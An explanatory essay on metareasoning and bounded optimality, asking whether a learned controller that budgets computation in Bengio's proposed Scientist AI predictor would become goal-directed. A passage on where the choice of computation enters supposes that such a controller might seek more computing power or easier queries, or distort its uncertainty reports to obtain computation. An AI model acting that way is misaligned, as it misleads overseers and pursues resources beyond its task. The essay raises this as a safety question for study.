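# Metareasoning and agency: does learning to budget computation make an inference system goal-directed?

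## What is metareasoning, and why does it matter for an AI meant only to predict?

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. A chess program does this when it spends most of its time on two promising moves and drops thirty others. So does a doctor who decides that another hour with the test results would not change the treatment. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, use the word for several kinds of control over problem solving, including choosing the next best step and deciding to stop early.

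Research on metareasoning developed around machines that act, where slow thinking has an obvious disadvantage. Metareasoning also matters for a machine that only states probabilities, because its computing power is limited too. For every question, a part of the machine called the controller has to determine which calculations to run and when to stop them. An engineer can write the controller by hand as a fixed rule, or a neural network can learn it from which past computations were useful.

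Some people want a predictor because it is not an agent, meaning that it does not choose actions in order to reach goals. A learned controller complicates this, because it chooses computations and training favours the choices that lead to better results. The issue matters for Scientist AI, a proposal from a research group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI as a machine for understanding the world, with no persistent goals that could drive actions or plans.

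### Why every real predictor approximates

Suppose the grass is wet one morning and someone asks whether it rained. On this lawn it rains on 20% of nights, and the sprinkler runs on 30% of nights whatever the weather. That makes four possible kinds of night:

| Rain | Sprinkler | How common | Chance of wet grass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.059 |
| yes | no | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.126 |
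| no | yes | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.192 |
| no | no | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 |

The last column adds up to 0.405, the overall chance of wet grass, and the two rainy rows contribute 0.185 of that. The probability of rain given wet grass is therefore 0.185/0.405, or about 0.46, up from a prior of 0.20 before anyone looked at the lawn. This new probability is the Bayesian posterior, which comes from weighting every possible case by how common it is and how strongly it predicts the evidence. Learning that the sprinkler was off leaves only two possible rows and raises the posterior to 0.82, while learning that it was on lowers the posterior to 0.24.

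The sprinkler wasn't part of the question, but computing the answer required a sum over both of its states. Statisticians call this step marginalization, and it takes most of the computation. Bengio and colleagues use the same lawn to show that a full answer has to include snow, sleet and every other cause of wet grass, in all their combinations. Each additional yes-or-no variable that isn't specified in the question doubles the number of rows. Thirty of them give more than a billion rows, and a hundred give about 10<sup>30</sup>.

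Some methods can skip much of this work when most of the statements are unrelated, but they don't help in general. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, cites a proof about belief networks, which are diagrams showing which statements depend directly on which. When the links form more than one path between statements, exact inference is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Horvitz adds that medicine often needs networks of this sort.

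So real systems approximate. Some draw a manageable number of cases at random and average over them, which is called Monte Carlo sampling. Others use a neural network trained to give the answer at once. This is called amortized inference, because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and every later query benefits from it. With either method, the result can differ from the posterior, and that error isn't caused by missing facts about the lawn. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting doubt computational uncertainty, which more computation on the same data would remove.

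### Scoring a probability

Training a system to report probabilities requires a way of marking them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and what happened, with 1 for "it rained" and 0 for "it did not". Lower is better. Someone who believes that rain has probability *p* and reports *q* can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

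Only the squared term in the second line depends on the report, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. The best report is therefore the actual belief and no other, which makes the score a proper scoring rule. With a belief of 0.46, reporting 0.46 gives an expected score of about 0.25, while exaggerating to 0.80 gives about 0.36.

The leftover term, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest when the belief *p* is one half and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The system can't change this term by choosing a different report, but it might change it by computing more and revising its belief. A proper scoring rule therefore determines what the system should report once it stops computing, but not how much it should compute.

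### From Good to bounded optimality

The British statistician I. J. Good brought that second problem into the theory of rational choice in 1971, according to the history in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995). Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality, which maximizes expected utility as though thinking took no time or effort, from "type II" rationality, which maximizes it "taking into account deliberation costs". (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is.) In chess, a type II player would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move before its time runs out. The economist Herbert Simon was also concerned with limited powers of deliberation, and worked mostly on rules that search until they find a good enough solution.

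Horvitz brought the idea to probabilistic inference. In Horvitz's main example, an automated system in an intensive-care unit has to decide whether to begin a costly treatment, and the decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. A sampling method estimates this probability more precisely the longer it runs, but the patient is struggling to breathe in the meantime. The value of the answer, discounted for delay, rises to a peak and then falls, and the system should stop at the peak even though more sampling would make the estimate more precise. If the patient suddenly worsens, delay does more harm, and a cruder method that improves quickly at first becomes a better choice than sampling. Under severe time pressure, a stored default rule can be better than both. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* describes a similar approach in Horvitz's later program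 Protos, where a metareasoner controlled how precisely the program inferred its probabilities and calculated when to halt.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald generalized the approach in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) credits their work with laying the field's theoretical foundations. The field treats computations as internal actions and looks for the best ones to perform. Unlike an outward action, which changes the world, a computation changes the system's beliefs and, through them, its decision.

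Type II rationality is hard to achieve in practice because finding the best sequence of computations is itself a computation, and Russell and Subramanian note that it is often harder than the original problem. They propose looking for the best program instead of the best deliberation on each occasion. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better in the same environment. Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for choosing well among the available inference strategies, and Russell and Wefald later applied it to the whole program.

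The shift matters for neural networks because training searches through the programs that a fixed architecture can run, though it may not find the best one. The intensive-care system does explicit metareasoning by estimating the value of further computation while the patient waits. A network can instead do amortized metareasoning, learning in advance which computations tend to help and then choosing them without estimating their value each time. A network trained this way may contain no line of code, and perhaps no internal quantity, that an engineer could identify as the estimated value of a computation.

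In the older work on intensive care, a good estimate is valuable because it can help the patient survive. A pure predictor only answers questions and has no patient to treat, so the value of its computations has to come from something else, most naturally the accuracy of its answers.

### The Scientist AI design

Much of the case for building such a system rests on distrust of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to choose actions that maximize its expected reward over time. Bengio and colleagues regard reinforcement learning and training on human behaviour as main ways that AI systems acquire unintended goals. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it outputs only a probability, which restricts its ability to affect the world, and its training is supposed to leave it without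 goals.

The 2025 version has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the observed data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging, in effect, over the predictions of all those theories. Nearly all the difficulty is in the inference. The paper illustrates this with the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page even though perfect play would take too much computation to work out. The inference machine is therefore a neural network that approximates the average, and the world model can generate as much training material for it as computing power allows.

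Like a human hunch, the network's immediate answer is fast and sometimes incoherent. For harder queries, Bengio and colleagues suggest an optional stage of variable length, in which the system generates explanations, arguments or proofs before it settles on a probability. They propose training this stage to find short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer to the particular question. In light of the history above, this is already a metareasoning objective, because the reduction in uncertainty is the benefit of a computation and keeping explanations short limits how much computation is used.

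*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current design, which divides the work differently. The Predictor receives a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data separate established facts from claims, so "the earth is flat" appears as something a particular source said. The training objective has its unique minimum at the Bayesian posterior, which extends the logic of a proper scoring rule to the whole system. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and its training never favours it for the effects its released answers would have (consequence-invariant training).

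The Explainer, a second trained model, proposes a small set of intermediate statements that might help with a given query, as a proof sketch helps in judging a conjecture. The Predictor then judges how likely those statements are to be true, and the system averages over several such sets. The scaffold around both models is ordinary code that calls the Predictor, checks a proposed answer for predicted harm, and releases or withholds it. Any planning or acting the system needs to do is supposed to happen in the scaffold, where people can inspect it.

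### Where the choice of computation enters

Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for computational efficiency and "not an independent source of truth". In the lawn example, the intermediate statement could be "the sprinkler ran", which has probability 0.62 given wet grass. Rain then has probability 0.24 if the statement is true and 0.82 if it is false. The weighted average is 0.46, the same as the posterior in the table. A perfectly coherent reasoner would get the same posterior with any other intermediate statement, or with none.

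A trained network is not perfectly coherent. Suppose its quick answer to "did it rain?" is 0.70, perhaps because wet grass appears in its training data mostly in connection with rain, while its answers for each sprinkler case, on or off, are sound. Reasoning through the sprinkler cases then corrects 0.70 to 0.46. Reasoning through the colour of the neighbour's car takes as much computation but leaves the answer at 0.70. How much of the error goes away therefore depends on which statements the Explainer picks, and it has many options, since a thousand candidate statements yield about eight trillion sets of five. The network's incoherence also gives the Explainer some influence over the final answer, which it would not have if the Predictor were perfectly coherent.

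The system must also choose when to stop. With one intermediate statement it could work out both branches, but with many it has to sample. Had it sampled the sprinkler once, its answer would have been either 0.24 or 0.82, with a typical error of about 0.28. A hundred draws reduce that error to about 0.03, and a second hundred only to 0.02. At some point another draw improves the answer too little to justify the extra computation, and that point depends on the query. The 2026 definition of the Explainer doesn't specify how many sets to draw or give a rule for ending the search. Bengio and colleagues also leave to future work the measurement of computational uncertainty, which a stopping rule would most naturally depend on.

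An engineer could fill the gap by using the same number of draws for every query. A learned controller would probably waste less, and the Explainer, already a learned component, makes half of the choice. Does learning to choose computations create a utility-guided controller, one that selects them by expected gain in accuracy minus a penalty for the computation used, as Good's type II player would? If so, what could it come to pursue? It might pursue only a good answer to the current query. But more computing power or easier later queries would also improve its results. A distorted report of the system's uncertainty might improve them too, if that report determines how much computation the system receives.

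## How much is one more computation worth?

A controller of the kind Good described has to value a calculation before its result is known. A firm deciding whether to pay for a market survey faces the same difficulty. It can work out how likely the survey is to change its plans, and how much better off it would then be. J. E. Matheson extended this reasoning to computation in 1968. According to *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015), Matheson combined a model of the original problem with a model of the computations, which makes choosing computations itself a decision problem.

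### The metalevel decision process

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches. The manager can run simulations, each of which gives a rough estimate of the danger to one city, but there isn't time to run many. Besides the original decision about which cities to evacuate, the manager must therefore decide which simulations to run and when to stop and give the order. This second problem is a metalevel decision process.

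Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, define such a process by four things:

- A state is a belief *b*, which sums up the results of the computations so far.
- The actions are the computations that the system could still run, plus the action of stopping.
- A computation moves the system from *b* to a new belief *b*′. The probability of each *b*′ is the probability that the system, at *b*, gives to the result that would produce it.
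- Each computation earns a reward of −*c*, where *c* is its cost. Stopping earns *U*(*b*), the expected utility of whichever action looks best at *b*.

The value of any way of running the process is the expected total of these rewards, which equals the expected utility of the final action minus *c* times the expected number of computations. Using the same *c* for every computation is a simplification. An engineer who wants a deadline or a budget can make the time already used part of the state.

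The reward for stopping is an expectation under the system's own beliefs, so the controller receives it before anyone knows whether a tornado will occur. Callaway and colleagues note that this expectation equals the true reward on average if the system's model is unbiased. If the model is biased, the controller optimizes the wrong quantity.

Let *V*(*b*) be the best total that any policy can expect from belief *b* onwards. At *b* the system either stops or runs some computation and continues from wherever that leads, so

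*V*(*b*) = max { *U*(*b*), max over computations of ( E[*V*(*b*′)] − *c* ) }.

Here E stands for the average over possible results. The value of a computation is what the system gains by running it and then continuing as well as possible, compared with stopping now:

value of computation = E[*V*(*b*′)] − *c* − *U*(*b*).

An optimal controller runs the computation with the highest value and stops when none has a positive value. This rule is hard to apply because the *V* on the right-hand side makes the value of one simulation depend on the value of every situation that could follow it.

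The one-step rule avoids this by putting *U*(*b*′) in place of *V*(*b*′), as if the system had to stop straight after the next computation:

one-step value = E[*U*(*b*′)] − *c* − *U*(*b*).

Stopping is always allowed, so *V*(*b*′) is never less than *U*(*b*′), and the one-step value never exceeds the true value. The rule can therefore stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove this, and they also show that stopping is optimal if the rule would stop at the present belief and at every belief that could follow.

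### Good's theorem

Apart from the time and resources it uses, could one more computation make the final decision worse on average? Good proved in 1967 that an observation could not. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the problem to a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. He asked why a gambler should prefer a probability that a horse will win based on many facts to one based on a single fact, when both can be correct for the evidence they use. Good's answer had forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

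The proof is short. Suppose someone has a menu of actions and can first make a free observation. For each action *a* and possible result *r*, let *g*(*a*, *r*) be the probability of *r* multiplied by the expected utility of *a* given *r*. A person who doesn't look must take the same action whatever the result would have been, and can expect at best

max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *g*(*a*, *r*).

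A person who looks can choose again for each result, and can expect

Σ<sub>*r*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> *g*(*a*, *r*).

The best single action from the first line is still available after every result, so each term of the second sum is at least as large as the corresponding term in the first. Adding the terms gives the theorem. Looking is strictly better if some possible result would make a different action better. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. If a government can set the best tax regime for each American state separately, total income can't be lower than under the best single regime for the whole country.

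The proof relies on several assumptions, and Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives examples where they fail. Looking must not change the facts, as it does when the comedian Lou Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The person must also expect to draw the right lesson from the result and act on it. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds the case of a crime novel reader who would rather not learn the ending, because knowing it would itself make the reader worse off.

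Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is harder to dismiss. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a glance shows the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, two of which are even. If it is at 52, two of the three possibilities are odd. So when the question is whether the position is odd or even, a glance always makes the wrong answer seem more likely. If a 60-cent bet on either answer paid $1 for being right, someone who looked first would buy the losing bet every time.

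The observer can't correct for this because they don't know exactly which three positions the glance has left open. Good's proof requires that different results leave open sets of possibilities that don't overlap, and here the sets overlap. Philosophers disagree about whether real glances work this way. A computation that returns a definite number avoids the problem, but a neural network that represents its own intermediate results only vaguely might not.

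### Treating a calculation as evidence

Applying the theorem to computation raises a more basic problem, because a textbook Bayesian is already certain of everything that follows logically from its beliefs. It would give the correct result of any calculation probability 1 before running it, so the calculation could never change its beliefs and its value would always be −*c*. In Skyrms's words, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." A metalevel decision process therefore needs to be uncertain about some of the logical consequences of its own beliefs.

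Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for any kind of learning that meets his condition M, including merely thinking something over. Under this condition, a reasoner who supposes that their degree of belief in a claim will be 0.9 after thinking must, on that supposition, already believe it to degree 0.9, and likewise for every other number. The average of the possible later beliefs therefore equals the present belief.

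The reason is geometrical. The expected utility of a fixed action is a straight line when plotted against a probability, and *U* is the height of the highest line at each point, so its graph can only bend upwards. On such a curve, averaging the heights at several points never gives less than the height at the average point. Since the average later belief is the present one, E[*U*(*b*′)] is at least *U*(*b*). *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) argues for a converse, that if a way of learning never foreseeably leads to harmful decisions, a principle of the same kind as condition M must hold, at least when the number of possibilities is finite.

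Ulysses fails the condition before he meets the sirens, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, yet this expectation doesn't make him any more confident now that they are. Skyrms points out that deliberation designed to produce good news fails in the same way. A predictor that looked only for arguments in favour of "yes" and took each one at face value would also fail.

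Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on work by Ian Hacking to give a fuller account of what such beliefs are about. A logic student halfway through a truth table can reasonably be unsure whether the formula is a tautology. Pettigrew describes this uncertainty as covering every world the student hasn't yet ruled out, including some that are logically impossible. Finishing the table rules out worlds just as looking out of the window does, and Good's theorem applies to both. Reasoning is worth doing if its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses, so a being that could reason without using any resources would have no excuse for not knowing every logical truth.

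Pettigrew doesn't specify how actual reasoning rules worlds out, but an engineer building a controller must. For each computation, the engineer needs a list of possible results, a probability for each result before the computation runs, and a rule for updating on it. The updated beliefs, weighted by those probabilities, must average to the current belief. It also helps to record what the system has learned about the world separately from how far its calculation has progressed. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) does this with two sets of beliefs, and a computation changes only the set that tracks the calculation.

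Deliberation needs a limit even when computation carries no penalty. If more information is always available and the decision can always wait, a policy of looking once more at every step never reaches a decision. Skyrms concludes that a strategy for deliberating has to be judged as a whole, including the chance that it never ends. If each computation carries a positive penalty, Hay and colleagues show that a policy with an infinite expected number of computations has infinitely negative value, so the optimal policy stops with probability 1.

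### Why choosing computations is not a bandit problem

In the bandit problem, a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds has to find out which pays best while paying for each play. Choosing what to simulate is a similar problem. Several strong Go programs used UCT, a method that applies a formula designed for the bandit problem to choose which line of play to simulate next.

Hay and colleagues argue that the resemblance to a bandit problem is misleading. A gambler loses money by trying a bad machine, but a program uses the same computing time whether it simulates a bad move or a good one. Bandit formulas therefore assign too few simulations to moves that currently look poor. They also have no rule for stopping, because their designers assumed that play continues forever.

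Choosing computations also differs mathematically from the standard bandit problem, in which each machine has a score that depends only on its own record, and playing the machine with the highest score is optimal. Hay and colleagues show with a small example that computations have no such score. A risky option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and a safer one is worth either 0.25 or 1.75. A fallback option has a known value. Learning the true value of either uncertain option reduces the payoff by 0.2.

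If the fallback is worth 0, examining the risky option first and then continuing optimally gains 0.05 over stopping at once, while starting with the safer option gains only about 0.01. If the fallback is worth 1, the order reverses, with gains of about 0.14 for starting with the risky option and 0.20 for starting with the safer one, even though the two uncertain options haven't changed. This is because the system can now switch to the fallback if the safer option turns out to be worth only 0.25. The value of a computation therefore depends on all the alternatives, including those it reveals nothing about.

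Hay and colleagues also tested policies based on the value of computation. One of them looks many computations ahead but considers only one option at a time. In simulated choices among 25 options, it clearly outperformed the bandit method and the one-step rule. The one-step rule stopped early, once no single further computation could change the choice.

In Go on a 9×9 board, a program that estimated the value of simulations won up to 64% of its games against plain UCT. It used these estimates only for choosing among its immediate moves and left the deeper search to UCT, because the theory didn't extend to the rest of the search tree. It also saved unused simulations for later moves, so running a simulation now meant giving up the value it would have had later in the game, which depends on future decisions.

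### When the answer is only a probability

So far *U*(*b*) has been the utility of an action such as evacuating a city. A pure predictor's only action is to report a number. Let *b* now be the system's probability that the answer to a query is yes. Under the Brier score, the best report is *b* itself, with an expected loss of *b*(1 − *b*), so *U*(*b*) = −*b*(1 − *b*). The rest of the theory still applies, and Pettigrew states a version of Good's theorem for this kind of score.

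With the Brier score, the benefit of a computation has a particularly simple form. The expected loss after one more computation is

E[*b*′(1 − *b*′)] = E[*b*′] − E[*b*′²].

By condition M, E[*b*′] = *b*. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so E[*b*′²] = *b*² + Var(*b*′). Therefore

E[*b*′(1 − *b*′)] = *b*(1 − *b*) − Var(*b*′).

The expected improvement equals the variance of the later belief, which is the average squared distance the belief will move. Under the one-step rule, a predictor runs a computation if this expected squared movement exceeds the penalty for running it.

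Choosing an action is different, because small changes in belief often don't affect the choice. In the model that Godara and Alemán study, an optimal controller never uses computation on a decision unless the computation ends up changing the choice. A predictor benefits from any change in belief, so if each check takes few enough resources, another is always worth running while it could still change the belief.

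Computing time must be valued in the same units as the accuracy score. Pettigrew notes that this requires an exchange rate between accuracy and everything else. For example, somebody has to decide how much computing time a given reduction in squared error is worth. Whether a system that makes this trade has a goal about the world is a separate, philosophical question.

### A worked query

Suppose a system starts a yes-or-no query with a probability of 0.5 for each answer. It can run independent checks, each of which gives the correct answer 80% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.05 on the Brier scale. Each check multiplies the odds in favour of the answer it supports by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a "yes" and a "no" cancel out. The system's probability therefore depends only on the lead, which is how many more checks support one answer than the other.

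| Lead | Belief in the leading answer | Expected Brier loss if the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 16/17 ≈ 0.941 | 0.0554 |
| 3 | 64/65 ≈ 0.985 | 0.0151 |

Stopping at once gives a loss of 0.25. One check moves the belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, a change of 0.3 either way. The square of that change is 0.09, which is more than the 0.05 penalty for a check, so under the one-step rule the check is worth running. Stopping after that check gives a total loss of 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.21.

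Now the lead is one. The next check agrees with the first with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which raises the belief to 0.941. With probability 0.32 it disagrees and returns the belief to 0.5. These two beliefs average to 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, as condition M requires. The expected loss after the check is

0.68 × 0.0554 + 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.1176.

That is 0.0424 less than the present 0.16, which doesn't cover the cost of 0.05. The one-step rule stops, with a total of 0.21.

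The system has stopped too early. The calculation counts a return to 0.5 as a loss of 0.25, but the system could then run one more check, which would bring the total down to 0.21, as it did at the start. The return happens with probability 0.32, so the one-step rule leaves out a benefit of at least 0.32 × 0.04 = 0.0128. This is more than the 0.0076 by which the second check seemed to raise the total, so the check is worth running.

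The optimal policy continues until the lead is two. Its cost is easy to work out if the checks come in pairs. Each pair agrees with probability 0.68, and then the system stops. Otherwise the two checks cancel and it is back where it started. It needs 1/0.68 ≈ 1.47 pairs on average, or about 2.94 checks, and it always finishes with a belief of 0.941 in one of the answers. The expected total is

2.9412 × 0.05 + 0.05536 = 0.14706 + 0.05536 = 0.20242,

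or about 0.2024.

The system cannot do better by going beyond a lead of two. Stopping there gives a loss of 0.0554. Another check adds a loss of 0.05 and has a 4/17 chance of disagreeing, which would reduce the lead to one. The system would then have to run another check or stop with a loss of 0.16, so it would lose at least another 0.05. Continuing therefore loses at least 0.05 + (4/17) × 0.05 = 0.0618, which is worse than stopping. At a lead of three or more, a single check adds a larger loss than stopping would.

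Here, the one-step rule loses only about 4% more than the optimal policy. At a lead of one, the two policies choose differently only when the penalty per check is between about 0.042 and 0.054. With a smaller penalty, they can differ at a larger lead. If the penalty is 0.01, the one-step rule stops at a lead of two, with an expected total of about 0.085, while the optimal policy continues to a lead of three, with an expected total of about 0.064.

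Hay and colleagues give a general upper bound on how many computations an optimal controller runs on average. The average total penalty for its computations can't exceed the value of learning the true answer at once, since otherwise it would do better to stop immediately. Here that value is 0.25 at the start and each check carries a penalty of 0.05, so the controller can't average more than 0.25/0.05 = 5 checks, and its actual average is 2.94.

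No such limit applies to a single query, because pairs of checks could go on cancelling indefinitely, as Hay and colleagues show with a very similar example. About one query in ten (0.32² = 0.10) needs six or more checks, which cost at least 0.30, more than the perfect answer was worth at the start. Continuing still makes sense after four checks that have cancelled out, because the money already spent can't be recovered and another pair of checks is worth as much as the first.

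Other problems do have a fixed limit. Suppose the system must choose between an option with a known success rate and one whose rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Hay and colleagues prove that if each simulation carries a penalty *c*, an optimal controller never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations of the unknown option, or 22 when *c* is 0.01. Later simulations can shift the estimate less than earlier ones could, so eventually another simulation isn't worth the penalty.

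The one-step rule does worse if the system has to answer the worked query with a plain yes or no. One check makes it right 80% of the time. A second check doesn't improve on that, because agreement leaves the answer unchanged and disagreement produces a tie. With three checks the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but the one-step rule never gets past the first check, however little computation the checks take, because the second has no benefit on its own. Under the Brier score, the second check has a benefit of 0.0424.

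Callaway and colleagues measured the size of the problem in a similar task, where a system gathers evidence and then predicts one of two outcomes for a reward of +1 or −1. Their method learned a policy that scored on average 20% better than the one-step rule over the range of computation penalties at which more than one observation was worthwhile. When the penalty was high enough, the one-step value matched the true value.

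All the totals for the worked query assume that the checks are independent. A neural network that examines the same question twice may well make the same mistake twice. In the extreme case, the second check always repeats the first, so the system stops with a belief of 0.941 in an answer that is right only 80% of the time. Its expected Brier loss is (0.941 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the two checks add another 0.10. The total is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have lost by running no checks. Good's theorem still holds, because it concerns the expected loss calculated from the system's own probabilities, which was 0.2024.

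## Can a system afford to reason about its own reasoning?

The totals for the worked query leave out the effort of finding the policy. Showing that the system should continue until the lead is two took several lines of arithmetic, and a controller that repeated this for every query would use computing time that could have gone to the checks. This hardly matters if a check takes an hour, but if a check takes a microsecond, the controller could easily use more time than it saves.

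Checking whether the controller's own calculation is worth running requires another decision about a computation. That decision needs its own controller, whose calculation would need checking too. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, describe this as an infinite regress of problems that require more and more computation. Every practical controller ends the regress by taking some step without first working out whether that step is worth taking.

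### How hard the problem is

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, show that choosing computations is hard even in simple settings. In one of their examples, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and has until 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities. It already has usable default routes, but it can save money by spending computing time on improving them, and it knows exactly how much each hour would save in each city. With five hours, a best plan spends three on the first city and two on the second, and saves 2.5. With six hours, the best plan spends all of them on the third city and saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan because the sixth hour spent on the third city adds at least 1.5 to the savings there.

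Deciding how many hours to spend on each of many cities is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, like exact inference in belief networks. The problem becomes easy if each hour spent on a city saves less than the one before. They note that returns tend to diminish, but often not from the start, because many algorithms begin with a set-up phase that brings no improvement.

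Uncertainty about the results adds another difficulty. A robot finds a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and a wrong guess destroys the robot, so it walks away unless it is certain. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, since being inside would prove that the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop a small object and listen. That test can't identify the gap by itself, so the one-step rule would give it no value, but the result helps the robot choose its next test. This plan has an expected utility of 5/12, against 1/3 for starting with any other test. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that planning such sequences is PSPACE-hard in general, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

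These results make it very unlikely that any controller can always find the best computations quickly. They concern the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm don't offer them as an argument against metareasoning.

Lin and colleagues consider an agent, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching, that can either run its planning program for another step or act on the program's current recommendation. Choosing well between the two is itself a decision problem, whose states combine the situation outside with the internal state of the planning program. They prove that solving this problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to the end. This looks more hopeful than the hardness results but doesn't contradict them, because the rover only decides when to run one given program and doesn't choose among many possible computations.

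Even so, they call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". The proof lists the planning program's internal states by running it until it finishes, by which time the rover has solved the problem it was deciding whether to think about. The proof also assumes that the controller starts with information about how the planning program will behave. Even a polynomial increase would force the rover to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which restarts the regress.

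Lin and colleagues therefore built a controller that uses the one-step rule and estimates the next improvement from the size of the last one. They tested it on an agent crossing a windy grid, whose initial plan was about ten times worse than the best one. The controller beat simpler rules, such as planning for a fixed number of steps, even when those rules had their best settings. It did poorly in a world where the wind carried the agent away from its goal while it was planning. Looking several steps ahead made performance worse than the one-step rule in their experiments, though in theory it should have helped. Each prediction rested on earlier ones, so the errors built up.

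### Ending the regress with a formula

Horvitz and Breese end the regress with a calculation that takes a small, fixed amount of time. In one of their models, an answer is worth 1 − e<sup>−*kt*</sup> after *t* seconds of computing, so it approaches its full value of 1 at a rate *k*. Each second of delay carries a penalty *c*. The gain from computing a moment longer is *k*e<sup>−*kt*</sup> per second, which falls until it equals *c* at

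*t*\* = ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*.

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the system should compute for 9.16 seconds. If *c*, the penalty for delay, doubles, it should stop after 2.23 seconds. Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds for solving the formula, however hard the problem is. The system always solves the formula, without first considering whether to.

They use the same approach to divide time between metareasoning and ordinary reasoning. Suppose the system can first look for a better way to solve the problem, and that *m* seconds of this planning raise the rate from *k* to *k* + *rm*. If the answer has to reach 90% of its full value, the total time is

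*m* + ln(10)/(*k* + *rm*),

which is smallest when (*k* + *rm*)² = *r* ln(10). With *k* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05, the system should plan for 4.8 seconds and then compute for 6.8. That is 11.6 seconds in all, compared with 23 seconds if it doesn't plan. But if *r* is below about 0.0043, planning takes more time than it saves and the best amount is zero.

The formula only works if the system already has values for *k*, *r* and *c*. Someone has to estimate them from earlier problems, which means much of the metareasoning happens before the query arrives.

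### Anytime algorithms

An anytime algorithm returns its best answer so far whenever it is interrupted, and its answers improve with time. Monte Carlo sampling is an example, since the average of the draws so far is always available. With such an algorithm, the controller only has to choose repeatedly between continuing and stopping.

To decide how long to compute, a system needs an estimate of how quickly its answer is likely to improve. Engineers compile this information in a table, called a performance profile, by running the algorithm on many sample problems. The simplest kind gives the probability of each level of answer quality after a given time, which is enough to fix the running time in advance. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) uses a dynamic profile, which gives the probability of each level after a further period, given the current level.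 A system can use this profile to stop early when progress is good or give up when it is poor.

Suppose a program is planning routes for one of the newspaper's fleets. Its current routes save $40, $50 or $90 over the default, each minute of computing costs $10, and the trucks leave in three minutes. The second column below is the dynamic profile. The other columns show the best choice and the expected savings minus the cost of any further computing.

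| Savings now | Savings after one more minute | 1 minute left | 2 minutes left | 3 minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 50% $40, 50% $50 | stop, $40 | continue, $42 | continue, $45.80 |
| $50 | 40% $50, 60% $90 | continue, $64 | continue, $69.60 | continue, $71.84 |
| $90 | 100% $90 | stop, $90 | stop, $90 | stop, $90 |

An engineer fills in the table starting from the deadline. With one minute left and savings of $50, continuing gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 − 10 = $64, which is better than stopping. With two minutes left and savings of $40, continuing gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 64 − 10 = $42. The second calculation reuses the result of the first, so the engineer can account for all later decisions without repeating any work. Hansen and Zilberstein call the finished list of choices a monitoring policy.

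The one-step rule would stop the program at $40 with three minutes left, because another minute gains $5 on average and costs $10. The rule doesn't account for the program having to pass through $50 to reach $90. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the one-step rule is optimal if the expected gain never rises as quality improves and the cost of a minute never falls. Here the expected gain rises from $5 at the $40 level to $24 at the $50 level.

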